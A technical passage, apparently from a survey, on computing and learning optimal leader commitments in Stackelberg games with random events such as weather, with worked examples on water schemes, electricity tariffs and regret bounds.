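| Yes or no | Actions, and signals to the follower | Polynomial time |

### A tree without weather

Ordinary backward induction fails for a committed leader, as the equipment example showed. Letchford and Conitzer's algorithm also works upwards from the leaves, but at each node it keeps every pair of payoffs the leader could achieve from there with a suitable commitment.

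At a leader's node, the algorithm collects the pairs from all the branches and adds mixtures of them, since the leader can randomise. At a follower's node, the leader can make the other branches unattractive by committing to punish the follower there, but the follower can still secure some minimum payoff on each. The algorithm therefore keeps only the pairs that give the follower at least the highest of these minimums. At the root, it picks the remaining pair that is best for the leader, then works back down to find the commitment that produces it.

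In an example from Bošanský and colleagues, the follower first chooses whether to stop, for a payoff of 2, or continue. If it continues, it chooses left or right, and the leader then moves. The leader can arrange for left to give the leader 2 and the follower 1, or for right to give the leader 1 and the follower 3. Both payoff pairs are possible once the follower has continued, but a follower who expects only 1 from continuing will stop at the start. The algorithm therefore discards the pair that gives the leader 2, and the most the leader can get is 1.

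For a tree with $n$ decision nodes and $m$ leaves, the running time is at most proportional to $nm^2$. Doubling both $n$ and $m$ therefore multiplies this bound by eight, which is manageable.

### Why weather makes the problem hard

Suppose a dam authority runs a water scheme, and a farmer decides in spring whether to join. Membership is worth 5 to the farmer. The summer then brings drought, heat or storms with equal probability. The authority asks the farmer to help by giving up water in a drought, pumping only at night in the heat, or taking floodwater onto the fields after a storm, and the farmer can refuse. The authority commits in advance to the kinds of weather in which it will fine a refusal. The fine equals the farmer's loss from helping, and the money goes to the treasury. As in Letchford's model, the follower, here the farmer, breaks ties in the leader's favour.

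| Weather | Value of help to the authority | Cost of helping to the farmer |
|---|---|---|
| Drought | 21 | 12 |
| Heat | 15 | 9 |
| Storms | 9 | 6 |

The farmer helps only when the authority has promised a fine. But the farmer joins before knowing the weather, so the farmer compares the 5 from membership with the average cost of helping over all three kinds of summer.

| Fine refusals in | Average value to the authority if the farmer joins | Average cost to the farmer | Does the farmer join? |
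|---|---|---|---|
| Drought | 7 | 4 | Yes |
| Heat and storms | 8 | 5 | Yes |
| Drought and storms | 10 | 6 | No |
| Drought and heat | 12 | 7 | No |
| All weather | 15 | 9 | No |

The authority should demand help in heat and storms but excuse the farmer in a drought, even though help in a drought is worth the most to the authority, both in total and relative to its cost to the farmer. Helping in a drought would use up 4 of the 5 units of cost that the farmer will accept, leaving too little for any other help.

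This is the *knapsack problem*, in which someone chooses the most valuable set of items that fits within a bag's weight limit. Each kind of weather is an item, the farmer's average cost is its weight, and the benefit of membership is the limit. Letchford shows how to turn any knapsack problem into a game of this form, so a polynomial-time algorithm for the games would also solve the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical because each new kind of weather doubles the number of combinations, and 30 kinds give more than a billion.

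Randomising the fine doesn't help the authority. If there is any chance of escaping the fine, the farmer prefers to refuse, so the authority gets nothing in that weather while still making membership less attractive.

The difficulty comes from the order of events. If all the weather came before the first decision, the leader could solve a separate tree for each kind of weather. That would be easy, but it would not help the authority in this example, because a farmer who already knew the weather would not accept a cost of 12, 9 or 6 in return for 5.

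### Rounding the leader's payoff

The knapsack problem is hard only when the numbers can be large. For small whole numbers, a quick method is to build a table of the lowest average cost to the farmer at which the authority can secure each payoff. Securing at least 7 requires a cost of 4, at least 8 requires 5, and at least 9 requires 6. The farmer won't accept a cost of 6, so the best payoff is 8. With 30 kinds of weather, each worth a whole number up to 10 on average, the table needs at most 301 entries, compared with about a billion combinations to check without it.

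Bošanský and colleagues extend this method to any tree with chance nodes by rounding the leader's payoffs to a grid. At every node, their algorithm stores the most the follower can receive while the leader gets at least each grid value. The leader chooses how far the result may fall short of the optimum, say by $\varepsilon$, and the running time is then proportional to at most

$$\left(\frac{UH}{\varepsilon}\right)^3T,$$

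where $U$ is the range of the leader's payoffs, $H$ the height of the tree and $T$ its size. Halving the permitted error multiplies this bound by eight, or by four if the leader doesn't randomise.

The algorithm rounds the leader's payoffs, which lowers what the leader earns only slightly. It does not round the follower's payoffs, because a small error in them can change the follower's choice and leave the leader with nothing. If the farmer's average cost were 5.1 and the authority rounded it to 5, the farmer would stay out and the authority would lose the whole 8.

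### Signals

In the example with the option to stop, going left gives the leader 2 and the follower 1, and going right gives the leader 1 and the follower 3. The leader could get only 1 because a follower who expected to go left would stop at the start. If the leader instead tosses a coin after the follower has continued, and uses it to tell the follower which way to go, the follower expects 2 before the toss. This equals its payoff from stopping, so it continues, and the leader's expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.5.

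The follower must also be willing to obey the signal after hearing it. If the coin sends the follower left, for a payoff of 1, the leader commits to punishing a move to the right so that it would also give the follower only 1. The follower then gains nothing by disobeying. The signal has to come after the follower decides to continue, because a follower who knew that the coin had come up left would stop.

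Signals help the dam authority in the same way. Suppose the authority demands help in every drought, in no storms, and in one third of hot summers. It chooses which hot summers by lottery after the farmer has joined. The farmer's average cost is $4+\tfrac13\times3=5$, so the farmer joins. The authority expects $7+\tfrac53\times1=8.67$, compared with 8 without the lottery. Because the lottery lets the authority include a fraction of an item in the knapsack, it can take the items in order of value per unit of cost until the knapsack is full.

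The lottery differs from a random fine because the farmer hears the result before deciding whether to help, so the fine is certain in the selected summers.

Signals restore polynomial time because they let the leader mix outcomes freely, so the possible payoffs for each kind of weather fill a polygon. Without signals, the leader has a list of separate outcomes for each kind of weather and may have to check every combination. The algorithm averages the polygons by sorting their edges by slope and joining them, so the number of edges adds up instead of multiplying. Bošanský and colleagues prove that the running time is at most proportional to $nm$, with or without weather. When the players sometimes move simultaneously, finding the best commitment without signals is NP-hard even in a tree without weather, but a single linear programme solves the problem with signals in polynomial time.

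The idea comes from *Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* (von Stengel and Forges, 2008), which studies a device that recommends each move to a player only when the player reaches that decision. Unless P = NP, a polynomial number of constraints cannot in general describe all such equilibria in games with chance moves. Bošanský and colleagues avoid this obstacle because both players in their games see the weather. Their result covers public rainfall, but not hail that only the farmer knows about. It also covers only one follower, since the problem is NP-hard with three or more players, even without chance moves.

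A leader can sometimes randomize using outside information instead of a coin. For example, the authority could demand help in a hot summer if the last digit of an official rainfall total, published after the farmer joins, falls in a set range. This would be an ordinary weather-contingent rule, and the farmer could check that the authority hadn't chosen the result.

Past moves can also serve as signals. Aradhye, Bošanský and Hlaváček (2021), in *Computing Stackelberg Equilibrium with Memory in Sequential Games*, study graphs in which different paths can lead to the same node, as when two summers leave a reservoir at the same level. Merging such paths saves a lot of space, but if the leader's rule can depend only on the current node, finding the best randomised rule is NP-hard even without weather. Aradhye and colleagues add a small public memory, including a "red flag" that goes up if the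 follower disobeys, after which the leader punishes it. This restores polynomial time when there is no weather, but the problem with weather remains NP-hard because Letchford's knapsack games are trees, where each node already reveals the whole history. Aradhye and colleagues therefore adapt the rounding method to graphs.

### From scenarios to a mixed-integer programme

Operations researchers usually start with a list of scenarios instead of a general tree. The one-period tariff with a fixed price shows the steps, with $\theta$ equal to 8 on a cool day and 12 on a hot one.

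The model has a separate copy of each decision for each scenario, with prices $p_c$ and $p_h$ for cool and hot days and quantities $q_c$ and $q_h$. A *non-anticipativity* constraint on the supplier then sets $p_c=p_h=p$. The same kind of constraint stopped the follower in Brotcorne and colleagues' model from foreseeing the sunshine.

The next step replaces the customer's problem with the conditions that its solution must satisfy. The customer maximises $\theta q-\tfrac12q^2-pq$ and cannot buy a negative amount, so in each scenario

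$$p-\theta_s+q_s-\mu_s=0,\qquad q_s\ge0,\qquad \mu_s\ge0,\qquad \mu_sq_s=0.$$

If the customer buys something, $\mu_s$ is zero and $q_s=\theta_s-p$. If the customer buys nothing, $\mu_s$ measures how far the price is above the value of the first unit.

The condition $\mu_sq_s=0$ says that at least one of the two numbers is zero, which optimisation software handles poorly in this form. The last step replaces it with a yes-or-no variable $z_s$, equal to 1 if the customer buys and 0 otherwise:

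$$q_s\le Mz_s,\qquad \mu_s\le M(1-z_s).$$

$M$ is a number large enough that it never rules out a valid solution. The result is a *mixed-integer programme*, in which only some variables must be whole numbers.

The supplier's revenue still contains the product $pq_s$. Multiplying the customer's first condition by $q_s$ turns this into $\theta_sq_s-q_s^2$, so the supplier's profit in scenario $s$ is $\theta_sq_s-\tfrac32q_s^2$. The software can now compare the cases. If the customer buys on both days, the best price is 6.67 and the expected profit is 14.67. If the customer buys only on hot days, the best price is 8 and the expected profit is 12. The first case is more profitable, so the software returns a price of 6.67, which matches the earlier calculation.

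Setting $M=12$ gives the correct answer, but with $M=3$ the customer could never buy more than 3 units, and the software would incorrectly report a best price of 9 and a profit of 11.25. A very large $M$ slows the search because the software begins by letting $z_s$ take fractional values, and the constraints then have almost no effect.

Burtscheidt and Claus show that with finitely many scenarios, a linear problem of this kind becomes one ordinary bilevel problem. Once the leader has decided, the follower's problems in different scenarios don't affect one another, so they can share a single objective. The same construction works for a leader who minimises the probability of a loss above some threshold, though this adds a binary variable for each scenario.

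If the follower chooses from a list of actions rather than choosing a quantity, the model can use a yes-or-no variable for each action. Letchford gives a programme of this kind for a leader who faces several possible types of follower. The variables select one response for each type, and the constraints ensure that no other response would be better for that type. The same algebra applies if the types are weather conditions that the follower sees before acting but the leader's commitment cannot depend on.

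### How quickly the scenarios multiply

With three possible kinds of weather in each period, the tree has $3^T$ endpoints after $T$ periods. A follower who sees each period's weather before acting needs a separate decision for every possible sequence of weather so far.

| Periods | Endpoints | Follower's decisions | Leader's decisions, fixed plan | Leader's decisions, weather-contingent rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
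| 4 | 81 | 120 | 4 | 120 |
| 8 | 6,561 | 9,840 | 8 | 9,840 |
| 12 | 531,441 | 797,160 | 12 | 797,160 |
| 24 | 282 billion | 424 billion | 24 | 424 billion |

A fixed plan involves few decisions by the leader, but the programme must still describe every response by the follower. With one binary variable per decision, a year of monthly prices requires 797,160 variables. An incentive rule requires even more decisions because it also depends on what the follower has done.

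Sampling shrinks the tree by keeping only some of the possible weather sequences. Burtscheidt and Claus prove that, under certain conditions, solutions based on finite approximations approach a solution of the true problem as the approximations improve. The conditions exclude cases in which very rare events have a large effect on the average. For example, a flood that costs 1,000 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year adds 1 to the expected yearly cost, but a sample of 100 years has about a 90 percent chance of containing no such flood.

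Small samples also make the leader too optimistic. Suppose the electricity supplier samples two days and chooses the best price for them. Averaged over all possible samples, the model predicts a profit of 16, but the chosen prices earn 13.33. The best price overall would earn 14.67. The prediction is too high because the supplier chooses the price to suit the same two days it uses to estimate the profit.

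In games with several periods, sampling must also preserve the follower's uncertainty about later periods. If a modeller samples whole summers and no two have the same June weather, the follower in the model can infer July's weather from June's. To keep July uncertain, the modeller has to sample several Julys for each June, so the number of paths in the tree again multiplies with each period. With ten samples at each branching point, six periods produce a million paths.

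A *decision rule* limits the leader to a simple formula, such as a price that rises in a straight line with the temperature. Twelve monthly formulas with two coefficients each need 24 numbers instead of 797,160. In the tariff and equipment examples, the best contingent prices are $2\theta/3$ and $\theta/2$, so restricting the leader to straight lines does not reduce the leader's payoff. It would if the best price levelled off at a cap.

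Imposing a formula on the follower is riskier than restricting the plan of a single decision-maker, which can only make the calculated payoff too low. A real follower will ignore the formula whenever another action gives a higher payoff, and the leader may then earn more or less than calculated.

A rolling horizon, which Brotcorne and colleagues used for half-hourly prices, replaces one huge problem with many small ones. With a four-month horizon, a year of monthly prices requires twelve problems of at most 120 nodes each. But the leader may break earlier promises each time it solves a new problem, which moves it back towards discretion. It can limit this by freezing near-term prices or by carrying a record of its promises from one calculation to the next.

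### An exact algorithm from 2026

The customer's optimality conditions rely on the payoff changing smoothly as the customer buys a little more or less, so they don't work for a follower who has to choose between whole items, such as which machines to run. Computing each response is then a hard problem, and the leader's problem is in general harder still. It is *$\Sigma_2^p$-hard*, so no mixed-integer linear programme of polynomial size can represent it unless NP = $\Sigma_2^p$, which most researchers think unlikely.

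*An Exact Algorithm for Mixed-Integer Bilevel Stochastic Problem*, posted in June 2026 and revised in August, covers such followers when the leader decides once, before the weather is known. The algorithm first lets the leader choose a separate plan for each scenario and applies penalties when the plans disagree. This splits the problem into one small problem per scenario, and the leader can do no better than their combined value. The algorithm then takes the plan closest to the others and works out how the follower would respond to it in every scenario, which gives a result the leader can certainly achieve.

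The difference between the two values is the *gap*. To narrow it, the algorithm adjusts the penalties and adds any better follower responses it has found. If progress stops, it rules out the current plan and continues. The paper proves that this process always ends with an optimal plan, but not that it ends soon.

Each problem had a time limit of one hour on a desktop computer, with one processor thread and at most 10 gigabytes of memory. One set of tests used the packing problem described earlier. The other used the wildfire problem, in which the leader decides how to treat areas of forest before the fire season and the follower, representing nature, starts the most damaging fires possible. For comparison, the tests included a 2019 method by Tavaslıoğlu and colleagues, which calculates in advance the value of the follower's best response to everything the leader might do.

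| | Packing problem | Wildfire problem |
|---|---|---|
| Test problems | 48 | 45 |
| Size | 50 to 500 items for each player | 10 to 100 areas |
| Scenarios | 100 to 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
| New algorithm: proved optimal | 0 | 3 |
| New algorithm: gap of at most 1% | 0 | 17 |
| New algorithm: gap of at most 10% | 37 | 29 |
| 2019 method: proved optimal | 1 | 3 |
| 2019 method: gave any bound | 39 | 3 |

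The three wildfire problems that the new algorithm solved had only ten areas and took 48, 185 and 610 seconds. All the other wildfire runs used the full hour. On the packing problems, the older method did better when it worked, bringing 11 of the 48 to within 1 percent. But it can't produce any results until it finishes its preparations, and on the wildfire problems it usually ran out of memory or time first. The new algorithm always produced a plan and a bound, although in the worst packing problem the gap between them was eleven times the value of the plan.

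For a leader with hundreds of scenarios, the new algorithm is therefore mainly useful for finding a plan and bounding how far it is from the best one. It doesn't yet handle a leader who commits to actions over many periods. For problems without uncertainty, the paper credits Lefebvre and Schmidt (2025) with the first reformulation that describes a follower's whole-number choices without relying on the value of the follower's best response.

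### Learning a policy by simulation

*Reinforcement learning* avoids building the tree by trying out a policy in a simulator, observing the payoff and adjusting the policy to raise it. Each trial simulates only one run of weather, so doubling the number of periods about doubles the time per trial, though learning a good policy may take many more trials.

The program must also learn the best commitment rather than the best reaction to the followers' current choices. In the equipment example with one fixed price, suppose the supplier and its customers both adjust in small steps, each taking the other's current choice as given. With equipment held at $k$, the supplier's profit changes with the price at the rate $10+k-2p$, while customers move towards $k=10-p$. They settle at a price of 6.67 and equipment of 3.33, which gives the supplier a profit of 44.4. If the supplier allowed for the customers'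 response, it would use the rate $20-4p$ instead, settle at a price of 5 and earn 50.

*Stackelberg POMDP* avoids this problem by putting the followers' learning inside the leader's simulator. Each trial begins with a phase in which the followers adapt to the leader's policy. The leader's payoff counts only after this phase, so it measures how well the policy does once followers have responded to it. The policy must not depend on which phase the simulation is in. Otherwise the program could learn to charge low prices while the followers adapt and high prices once the payoff counts, and the leader would not be committed to the prices the followers had adapted to.

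Such a program can handle games too large for a scenario tree, but it doesn't bound how much better another policy might be. If the simulated followers haven't finished adapting, or if real customers respond differently, the leader may learn a policy that works only in the simulator. A sensible first test is therefore to run the program on a small version of the game, for which an exact method can find the best commitment.

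## A leader who must learn how followers respond

A leader who does not know the follower's payoffs has to learn from how real followers respond, and the mistakes it makes while learning lower its own payoff.

Suppose a water authority pays farmers not to pump for a day. Each morning everyone learns whether the day will be wet or dry. The authority then posts a payment, and one farmer, a different one each day, accepts or refuses it. Some farmers have storage tanks, so stopping costs them less.

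| | Wet day | Dry day |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the authority of a day without pumping | 4 | 9 |
| Cost to a farmer with a tank | 1 | 3 |
| Cost to a farmer without a tank | 2 | 6 |

The authority knows these figures but not the share $p$ of farmers who have tanks. On a wet day, a payment of 2 persuades everyone and earns 2, while a payment of 1 persuades only farmers with tanks and earns $3p$ on average. On a dry day, a payment of 6 earns 3 and a payment of 3 earns $6p$. The best rule therefore depends on $p$.

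| Share with tanks | Payment on wet days | Payment on dry days |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | 2 | 6 |
| Between 1/2 and 2/3 | 2 | 3 |
| Above 2/3 | 1 | 3 |

Harris, Wu and Balcan (2024) study games of this form in *Regret Minimization in Stackelberg Games with Side Information*. In each of $T$ rounds, both players see a *context*, such as the weather. The leader then commits to an action or a lottery over actions, and a follower of one of $K$ types responds. The leader knows what each type wants, but not which type it faces.

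They measure the leader's performance by its *contextual Stackelberg regret*:

$$R(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[L\big(\pi^*(w_t),b_t^*,w_t\big)-L\big(a_t,b_t,w_t\big)\Big].$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the rule from weather to action that would have earned the most in hindsight, and $b_t^*$ is how the follower in round $t$ would have responded to it. Suppose there are 50 wet and 50 dry days, and 30 of the farmers on each kind of day have tanks. Paying 2 on wet days and 3 on dry days would have earned 280. An authority that paid 2 and 6 earned 250, so its regret is 30. An algorithm has *no regret* if $R(T)/T$ shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows.

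### Why no algorithm works for every sequence

Suppose an adversary chooses both the weather and the followers. Each morning the authority sends its only inspector to the north or south bank of a river, and earns 1 if someone is pumping there. A northern farmer pumps on days hotter than some cutoff between 20 and 30 degrees, and a southern farmer pumps on all other days. The authority doesn't know the cutoff.

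The adversary makes the first day 25 degrees and tosses a coin to decide which farmer pumps. If the northern farmer pumps, the cutoff must be below 25, so the adversary makes the next day 22.5 degrees and tosses again. Each temperature splits the range of possible cutoffs in half, so past days never help the authority guess the next farmer. The authority is therefore right half the time on average, while a rule with the correct cutoff would be right every day, so the authority's expected regret is $T/2$.

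Harris and colleagues prove the general result by reducing the problem of guessing a threshold to a game like this one. They give each point to the leader's algorithm as the context, use the leader's probability of choosing one action as the guess, and report the correct label as the follower's type. The two problems then have the same regret, so a no-regret algorithm for the game would yield one for the threshold problem, where none exists.

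To keep forcing mistakes, the adversary needs ever finer differences in temperature. If the thermometer reads only to a tenth of a degree, there are about a hundred distinguishable cutoffs. An authority that always predicts the response implied by most of the remaining cutoffs eliminates at least half of them with each mistake, so it makes at most six mistakes.

Balcan, Fragkia and Harris (2025), in *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games*, generalise this exception. Their leader has a possibly infinite list of rules for how the context determines the follower's type, and one of them is correct. They define the *Stackelberg-Littlestone dimension*, which equals the lowest regret a deterministic algorithm can guarantee, even if an adversary chooses the contexts. If this dimension is finite, the leader's total regret stays bounded however long the game lasts.

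This dimension measures how much the leader loses rather than how often it misidentifies the follower. Suppose there are three kinds of weather and three types of follower, each type appears in only one kind of weather, and the leader earns 1 for matching the type. An adversary can force two wrong predictions, but a leader who randomises has an expected loss of 2/3 on the first kind of weather, 1/2 on the second and nothing on the third, for a total of 7/6. In another example from the paper, predicting the type is impossibly hard, but the leader's best action is the same for the types that are easy to confuse, so it has nothing to learn.

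### Two cases in which learning works

Harris and colleagues also show that the leader can learn without such a list if either the followers or the contexts are random.

First suppose that each follower is drawn independently from the same population, whatever the weather, and that the leader learns the follower's type after each round. The leader can then use a *greedy* algorithm, which estimates the mix of types from past rounds and plays the best action against that mix in today's weather. In the farming example, the authority counts the tanks it has seen and looks up the payment in the table. It can use what it learned in a wet month to set the payment on the first dry day, so an adversary gains little by choosing the weather.

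After $t$ rounds, the error in the estimated mix is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt t$. The leader's loss in each round is at most proportional to this error, so the total loss over $T$ rounds grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt T$ at most. The exact bound also includes a logarithm and the smaller of $K$ and the number of follower actions, $A_f$.

In the opposite case, the contexts are independent draws from one distribution, and an adversary chooses each follower without knowing that day's context. The mix of types may never settle down, so Harris and colleagues use *Hedge*, an algorithm that keeps a list of rules and chooses among them at random. It gives each rule a weight proportional to

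$$\exp\big(\eta\times\text{what the rule would have earned so far}\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets how quickly the weights react. The farming example needs only the three rules in the table. In general, the list contains the best rule for each of a fine grid of possible mixes, which makes roughly $T^K$ rules. Hedge's regret grows with the square root of $T$ times the logarithm of the number of rules, which gives $\sqrt{KT\log T}$.

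The greedy algorithm's assumptions suit daily weather better, because they allow for seasons, heat waves and a changing climate. They fail if the weather affects who turns up, for example if farmers without tanks apply mainly in droughts. In simulations with five types of follower, the two algorithms performed about equally well, and both clearly beat an older algorithm that ignores the context.

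### Seeing only what the follower does

Often the leader sees the follower's action but never learns the follower's type, a setting called *bandit feedback*. If the authority pays 2 on a wet day, every farmer accepts, so it doesn't learn how many have tanks. Suppose nine farmers in ten have tanks but the authority believes that only half do. In a long wet spell it will keep paying 2 and earning 2, although paying 1 would earn 2.7 on average. To find this out, it has to try a payment it believes is worse.

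For random followers, Harris and colleagues have the leader experiment first and then act on what it has learned. Experimenting for $N$ rounds adds regret at most proportional to $N$. The remaining error adds about $1/\sqrt N$ per round, or $T/\sqrt N$ over the game's $T$ rounds. These two amounts balance when $N$ is about $T^{2/3}$, so the total regret also grows at that rate. For random contexts, they have the leader divide the game into blocks, experiment within each block and use Hedge from one block to the next, again with regret of about $T^{2/3}$. Both results require that the followers' payoffs do not depend on the context, so neither applies to the farmers in this example.

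Balcan, Bernasconi and colleagues (2025), in *Nearly-Optimal Bandit Learning in Stackelberg Games with Side Information*, drop that requirement and reduce the regret to about $\sqrt T$, which matches the known lower bound apart from logarithms. They describe each action by the list of payoffs it would bring the leader against each type. On a wet day, a payment of 1 becomes $(3,0)$ and a payment of 2 becomes $(2,2)$, with farmers who have tanks listed first. On a dry day, the payments of 3 and 6 become $(6,0)$ and $(3,3)$. The expected payoff is then

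$$p\times\text{first number}+(1-p)\times\text{second number}.$$

The follower's response can jump as the payment changes, but this formula is linear in the unknown mix, and the mix is the same in all weather. The leader can therefore use existing algorithms for *linear contextual bandits*. In these problems, a decision-maker repeatedly chooses from a changing list of options whose average payoffs are linear in the same unknown numbers.

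When followers are drawn at random, Balcan and colleagues use an algorithm that keeps a range of plausible mixes and picks the action with the highest payoff under the most favourable mix. If the share of tanks could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8, a payment of 1 on a wet day might earn as much as 2.4, so the authority tries it. Once the data bring the top of the range below 2/3, the authority goes back to paying 2. It earns while it experiments, so it needs no separate trial period. When an adversary chooses the followers, there is no fixed mix to estimate, so Balcan and colleagues use a different bandit algorithm.

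The table gives the growth of regret in each case, without constant factors.

| Who chooses | Leader learns the type | Leader sees only the action, 2024 | Leader sees only the action, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary chooses both | $T$ | $T$ | $T$ |
| Random followers, adversarial contexts | $\min\{K,A_f\}\sqrt{T\log T}$ | $K^{2/3}A_f^{2/3}T^{2/3}\log^{1/3}T$ | $K\sqrt T\log T$ |
| Random contexts, adversarial followers | $\sqrt{KT\log T}+K$ | $KA_f^{1/3}T^{2/3}\log^{1/3}T$ | $K^{2.5}\sqrt T\log T$ |

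These rates describe very long games. With five types and ten years of daily rounds, $K^{2.5}\sqrt T\log T$ is about 27,700, but a leader whose payoffs lie between −1 and 1 cannot lose more than 7,300 in that time. The guarantee may therefore be uninformative for a real tariff, even if the algorithm works well. In simulations of 200 rounds with random contexts and followers, the 2025 algorithm for random followers did much better than the 2024 one in games that both could handle. Its computing time per round can grow exponentially with the size of the game.

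The 2025 results still assume that the leader knows what each type wants. They allow the leader's own payoffs to be unknown if these are linear in the context, but the bound is then larger.

*Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) studies a leader who doesn't know the types' payoffs, in games without contexts. If the leader sees only the follower's actions, regret can grow exponentially with the number of bits needed to write those payoffs down. With 32-bit numbers, it can be of the order of $2^{64}$. In the games that prove this, only a tiny set of commitments earns the leader anything, and all the others produce the same response, so the leader has nothing to guide the search. If the leader also learns the type after each round, regret of about $\sqrt T$ is possible again.

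### When the state carries over

Each round of these games starts afresh. *No-Regret Learning in Dynamic Stackelberg Games* (Lauffer, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2022) adds a state that carries over from round to round and that both players' actions can change. In its example, park rangers announce each month how likely they are to patrol each region, and poachers then choose where to lay snares. Distant patrols use up more of the rangers' yearly budget, and poaching does more harm in October and November, when rhinos mate. The budget depends on what the rangers do, but the mating season, like the weather, doesn't depend on either player's actions.

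The leader faces the same follower throughout and knows how the state moves. The follower's payoffs are a weighted sum of $p$ known features (here $p$ is not a share of farmers), but the leader does not know the weights. Each response shows which action the follower preferred, and this rules out some of the possible weights. Before each year, the leader works backwards through the months and picks the plan that does best under the most favourable weights still possible. If the follower then does something unexpected, the leader can rule out more weights.

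The leader would learn little from the failure of a plan that relied on the follower being almost indifferent. The algorithm therefore requires the predicted response to beat the alternatives by a margin $\varepsilon$. This reduces the leader's payoff by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$ each year, but limits the number of wrong predictions to $(2/\varepsilon)^{p-1}$. Balancing the two effects gives regret that grows as $T^{1-1/p}$, where $T$ is now the number of years. With two features, regret grows as $\sqrt T$, but with ten it grows as $T^{0.9}$, which is barely slower than the linear growth expected without learning.

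The bound doesn't depend on the number of states because the follower's payoffs are the same in every state. So what the rangers learn in March still applies in October. But this assumption rules out a follower who reacts to the weather, or a farmer who cares how much water is left in the reservoir. Harris and colleagues let the weather affect the follower but let nothing carry over between rounds, while Lauffer and colleagues do the reverse.

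### Followers who look ahead

In all these models, followers care only about the current round, because they either appear once or are short-sighted. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) calls this the usual assumption in research on learning in Stackelberg games. A promise about prices in the next heat wave therefore has no effect on what followers do today.

Regret also doesn't measure the gain from such promises. The electricity supplier in the equipment example could treat its customers' equipment as part of the context. It would then have zero regret when charging the same prices as under discretion, because no other rule would have earned more from customers with that equipment. But it would earn more if, before customers bought their equipment, it committed to a price that depends on the weather.

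Followers who look ahead can also mislead a leader who is learning. A buyer may refuse a price worth paying so that the seller thinks demand is weak and lowers the price. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, showed that a seller can still learn with no regret if the buyer values future gains less than present ones. If the buyer is perfectly patient, the regret of every algorithm grows in proportion to $T$.

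A leader can make deception less attractive by reacting slowly. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, let the leader use each response only after a delay of $D$ rounds. If the follower's payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and it values each round at $\gamma$ times the one before, the most it can gain by misleading the leader is

$$\gamma^D+\gamma^{D+1}+\dots=\frac{\gamma^D}{1-\gamma}.$$

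The follower will therefore never sacrifice more than this in the current round. To keep the sacrifice below 0.1, the leader needs a delay of 44 rounds if $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 688 rounds if it is 0.99. The leader also needs an algorithm that tolerates slightly wrong responses. For a seller facing unknown demand, the resulting regret is about $\sqrt T+1/(1-\gamma)$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The part due to the follower's patience therefore hardly grows with the length of the game.

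*Incentive-aware Contextual Pricing with Non-parametric Market Noise* (Golrezaei, Jaillet and Liang, 2019) studies repeated auctions with both forward-looking buyers and contexts. The seller sets minimum prices and occasionally picks one buyer at random to take part alone. When $d$ numbers describe the context, regret grows at about $\sqrt{dT}$, the same rate as with truthful buyers.

These methods are mostly designed to make a patient follower behave like a short-sighted one. Haghtalab and colleagues compare the leader with one who plays the best single-round commitment in every round. *Learning to Lead* (2025) studies an agent who may misreport its private information, and it also uses a short-sighted agent as its benchmark. A leader who meets either benchmark may still miss the gains from promises.

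Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, instead look for the leader's best policy over the whole game, against a follower who is as patient as the leader and has one fixed type. They start from a known negative result that a seller facing a single buyer with a fixed valuation can do no better than charge the best one-round price every time, because the buyer will reject a high price if they expect to pay more after accepting it. *Optimal Pricing in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions* (2018) finds that this result holds only when buyer and seller discount the future equally.

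Albert and colleagues show that the negative result can also fail in other ways. Suppose a buyer's valuation is 8, 35 or 96 with equal probability, and the game lasts two rounds. If the seller can charge 96, it should do so in both rounds, earning an average of 32 per round. But suppose it can charge only 22, 40 or 61, or offer a lottery over these prices that the buyer must accept or refuse before the draw. The best fixed offer is then a lottery with an average price of 35, which earns 23.33 per round. The seller can raise this to 26.17 by charging 61 in the first round, then charging 61 again if the buyer accepts and offering the lottery if the buyer refuses. A buyer with a valuation of 96 gains 70 by accepting 61 twice and only 61 by waiting for the lottery, so it doesn't pretend to have a lower valuation.

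In another two-round example, the leader gains more from being able to promise a better second round than from knowing the follower's type. A leader who knew the type but had to commit to the same strategy in both rounds would earn 5.17 per round on average. Under the best policy, a leader who doesn't know the type in advance earns 5.38, because the leader promises one type a better second round if it takes a first-round action it would otherwise avoid.

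Albert and colleagues also prove that in random games with enough follower types and rounds, the leader can almost always gain by learning, but it must be able to commit to how it will use what it learns. Finding the best policy is NP-hard even though their model has no exogenous information, such as weather. In their tests, a simpler policy that learns only in the first few rounds performed nearly as well as the best one.
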